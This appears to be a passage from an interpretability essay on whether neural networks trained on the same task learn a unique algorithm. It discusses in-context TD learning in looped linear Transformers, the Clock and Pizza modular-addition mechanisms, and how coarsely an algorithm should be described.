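The restricted weight space sets the feature rows of P to zero, so the features stay the same from layer to layer. This would rule out a shortcut for value estimation comparable to GD++, which is faster because it changes the inputs. The TD and MC runs may have used this restriction, but the earlier runs with TD alone reached the TD pattern without it.

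Linear layers also favour this kind of algorithm. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* notes that, in regression, attention computes the products of inputs that gradient descent requires. TD needs the same kind of product.

The design excluded most of the well-known alternatives before training began, so the premise that nothing in the design forced the outcome is too strong. The experiments support only a preference for TD over residual gradient among the few methods that remained.

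### Equally good networks that differ inside

Even if all the premises held for this one model, the conclusion would also require that networks in general learn the same algorithm for the same task. The best-known counterexample is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) reports that small Transformers trained to add modulo 59 learned two different algorithms.

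The Clock and Pizza methods both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock method adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their sum, 390°, is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. It then doubles that angle to get 30°.

The methods differ in how strongly they support the answer. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, their scores for a candidate c are

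Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The additional factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, so every candidate scores zero.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
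| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Trained networks get around this weakness by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

Zhong and colleagues trained all their networks on the same data and used the additional factor to identify which method each one had learned. In a network whose attention was fixed to be uniform, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary trainable attention used the Clock method. As they varied the width of the network and the strength of attention, the method that networks tended to learn changed abruptly. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza side by side, and others used neither method.

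Changing the random seed may be enough to change the learned algorithm. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100 percent accuracy, whether a binary sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. To find the units that carry this information, the experiment replaces their activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes to match that input. The smallest group of units for which this works at least 90 percent of the time has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. This shows that the circuits differ, but the algorithms may still be the same, because a network could spread the same variable over more units.

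Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, compared Transformers for in-context regression that differed only in their seed. They altered prompts to make one model give a chosen wrong answer, then tried those prompts on the others. The altered prompts transferred well between small models but less well as the models got larger, although all the models did similarly well on ordinary prompts. The larger models may therefore have learned different algorithms, but Anwar and colleagues caution that they could also have learned different versions of the same one, since the test does not look inside the networks.

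A 2023 study of bracket languages by Wen and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. Vladymyrov and colleagues summarize it as showing that the algorithm in a Transformer can be difficult to interpret without very strong restrictions. The TD experiment has such restrictions, which make its result clear but may also prevent it from applying to other networks.

### When two networks run the same algorithm

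*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets the modular addition results, arguing that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares them to two programs that run breadth-first search, one storing the points of a network in a linked list and the other in a queue. Both programs visit all the neighbours of a point before moving further out.

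The networks share an algorithm that is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each hidden unit responds to a set of numbers at roughly equal intervals around the circle, and units with different frequencies respond to sets with different spacing. The correct answer belongs to all of these sets, so it gets the highest total.

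McCracken and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, five random frequencies modulo 59 have at least a 90 percent chance of scoring the correct answer above every other by at least a tenth of the correct answer's score. For a modulus 100 times as large, nine frequencies are enough. They trained Transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies the networks used grew roughly as predicted. After they relabelled the numbers so that every unit had the same frequency, units from Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks looked alike.

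McCracken and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues can both be correct. The formula that McCracken and colleagues use for the scores adds up terms of the form cos(w(k − a − b)), where k is the candidate answer. It leaves out the factor that depends on a − b, and that factor is what separates Pizza from Clock. Their more abstract account predicts how many frequencies a network will need, while the detailed account from Zhong and colleagues predicts which pairs of numbers a Pizza network will do worse on.

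An algorithm can also be described in more detail. Zhong and colleagues checked the outputs of a layer in the Pizza network for every possible input and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer's method as numerical integration. Two networks could both run Pizza and still double the angle in different ways.

A proposed abstract algorithm can also turn out to be wrong. One earlier proposal was that networks learn both modular addition and the composition of permutations by a single matrix-based method. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

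The TD network can be described at the same levels of detail. If only the final values count, TD, residual gradient and Monte Carlo are the same algorithm, because each can reach the correct values. If an algorithm is any procedure that repeatedly corrects an estimate, TD and residual gradient are still the same. They differ if the direction of the correction also counts, and two TD networks with different step sizes differ if step size counts as well.

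It is therefore easy to make a claim of uniqueness true by describing the algorithm coarsely enough, but the claim is then uninformative. Researchers need to choose the level of description before they compare the networks, and the description should make predictions that could turn out false, such as which errors a network makes with fewer layers. A simple yes or no may also be too crude. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes the standard definition of a match between an algorithm and a network for not allowing partial matches. Since activations are real numbers, it proposes measuring how far apart the algorithm and the network are.

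### What carries over from one model to another

Several weaker claims survive these objections. They differ in how much a researcher who has interpreted one network may assume about the next.

The most ambitious claim is that the algorithm is unique for a given architecture and task distribution. If so, a researcher could analyse one looped linear Transformer and apply the result to others with the same design and tasks, whatever their seed and whether they were trained by TD or MC. A new mask, prompt layout, type of attention or set of tasks would require a new analysis. In regression, for example, Vladymyrov and colleagues found that linear Transformers no longer settled on GD++ when the amount of noise in the labels varied between prompts. They learned a more accurate method that also shrinks its predictions when the labels look noisy. The ideal shrinkage factor is roughly n/(n + σ²)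 for n examples and noise variance σ², so with 20 examples it is 0.8 at a variance of 5 and 0.5 at a variance of 20.

No theorem yet proves this kind of uniqueness for TD and MC training. The closest convergence result, in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, shows that training a one-layer network leads to a family of equivalent weights that all carry out SARSA, a relative of TD that learns the values of actions. But training has to start near that family, and the loss trains the network to copy SARSA's updates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training would lead to SARSA if the loss didn't target it.

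Uniqueness up to step size fits the published evidence better, since the pictures show the pattern of the weights but not their scale. In this case, the form of the update carries over to a new network, meaning which blocks of P and Q matter, what signs they have, and what each column contributes. The accuracy does not carry over, so a researcher has to measure the new network's step size before predicting how large its errors will be or whether its estimates will diverge.

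The most cautious claim is that training favours TD without always producing it. In that case, an interpretation of one network is only a hypothesis about the next, but it identifies what to check first. In a looped linear Transformer, the first thing to check is the lower blocks of Q, where residual gradient would leave a diagonal. The strength of the preference is uncertain because Wang, Chandra and Zhang published averages rather than individual runs. Even if all 20 runs with one objective had ended with TD, another algorithm could still turn up in as many as 14 percent of runs, at the 95 percent confidence level.
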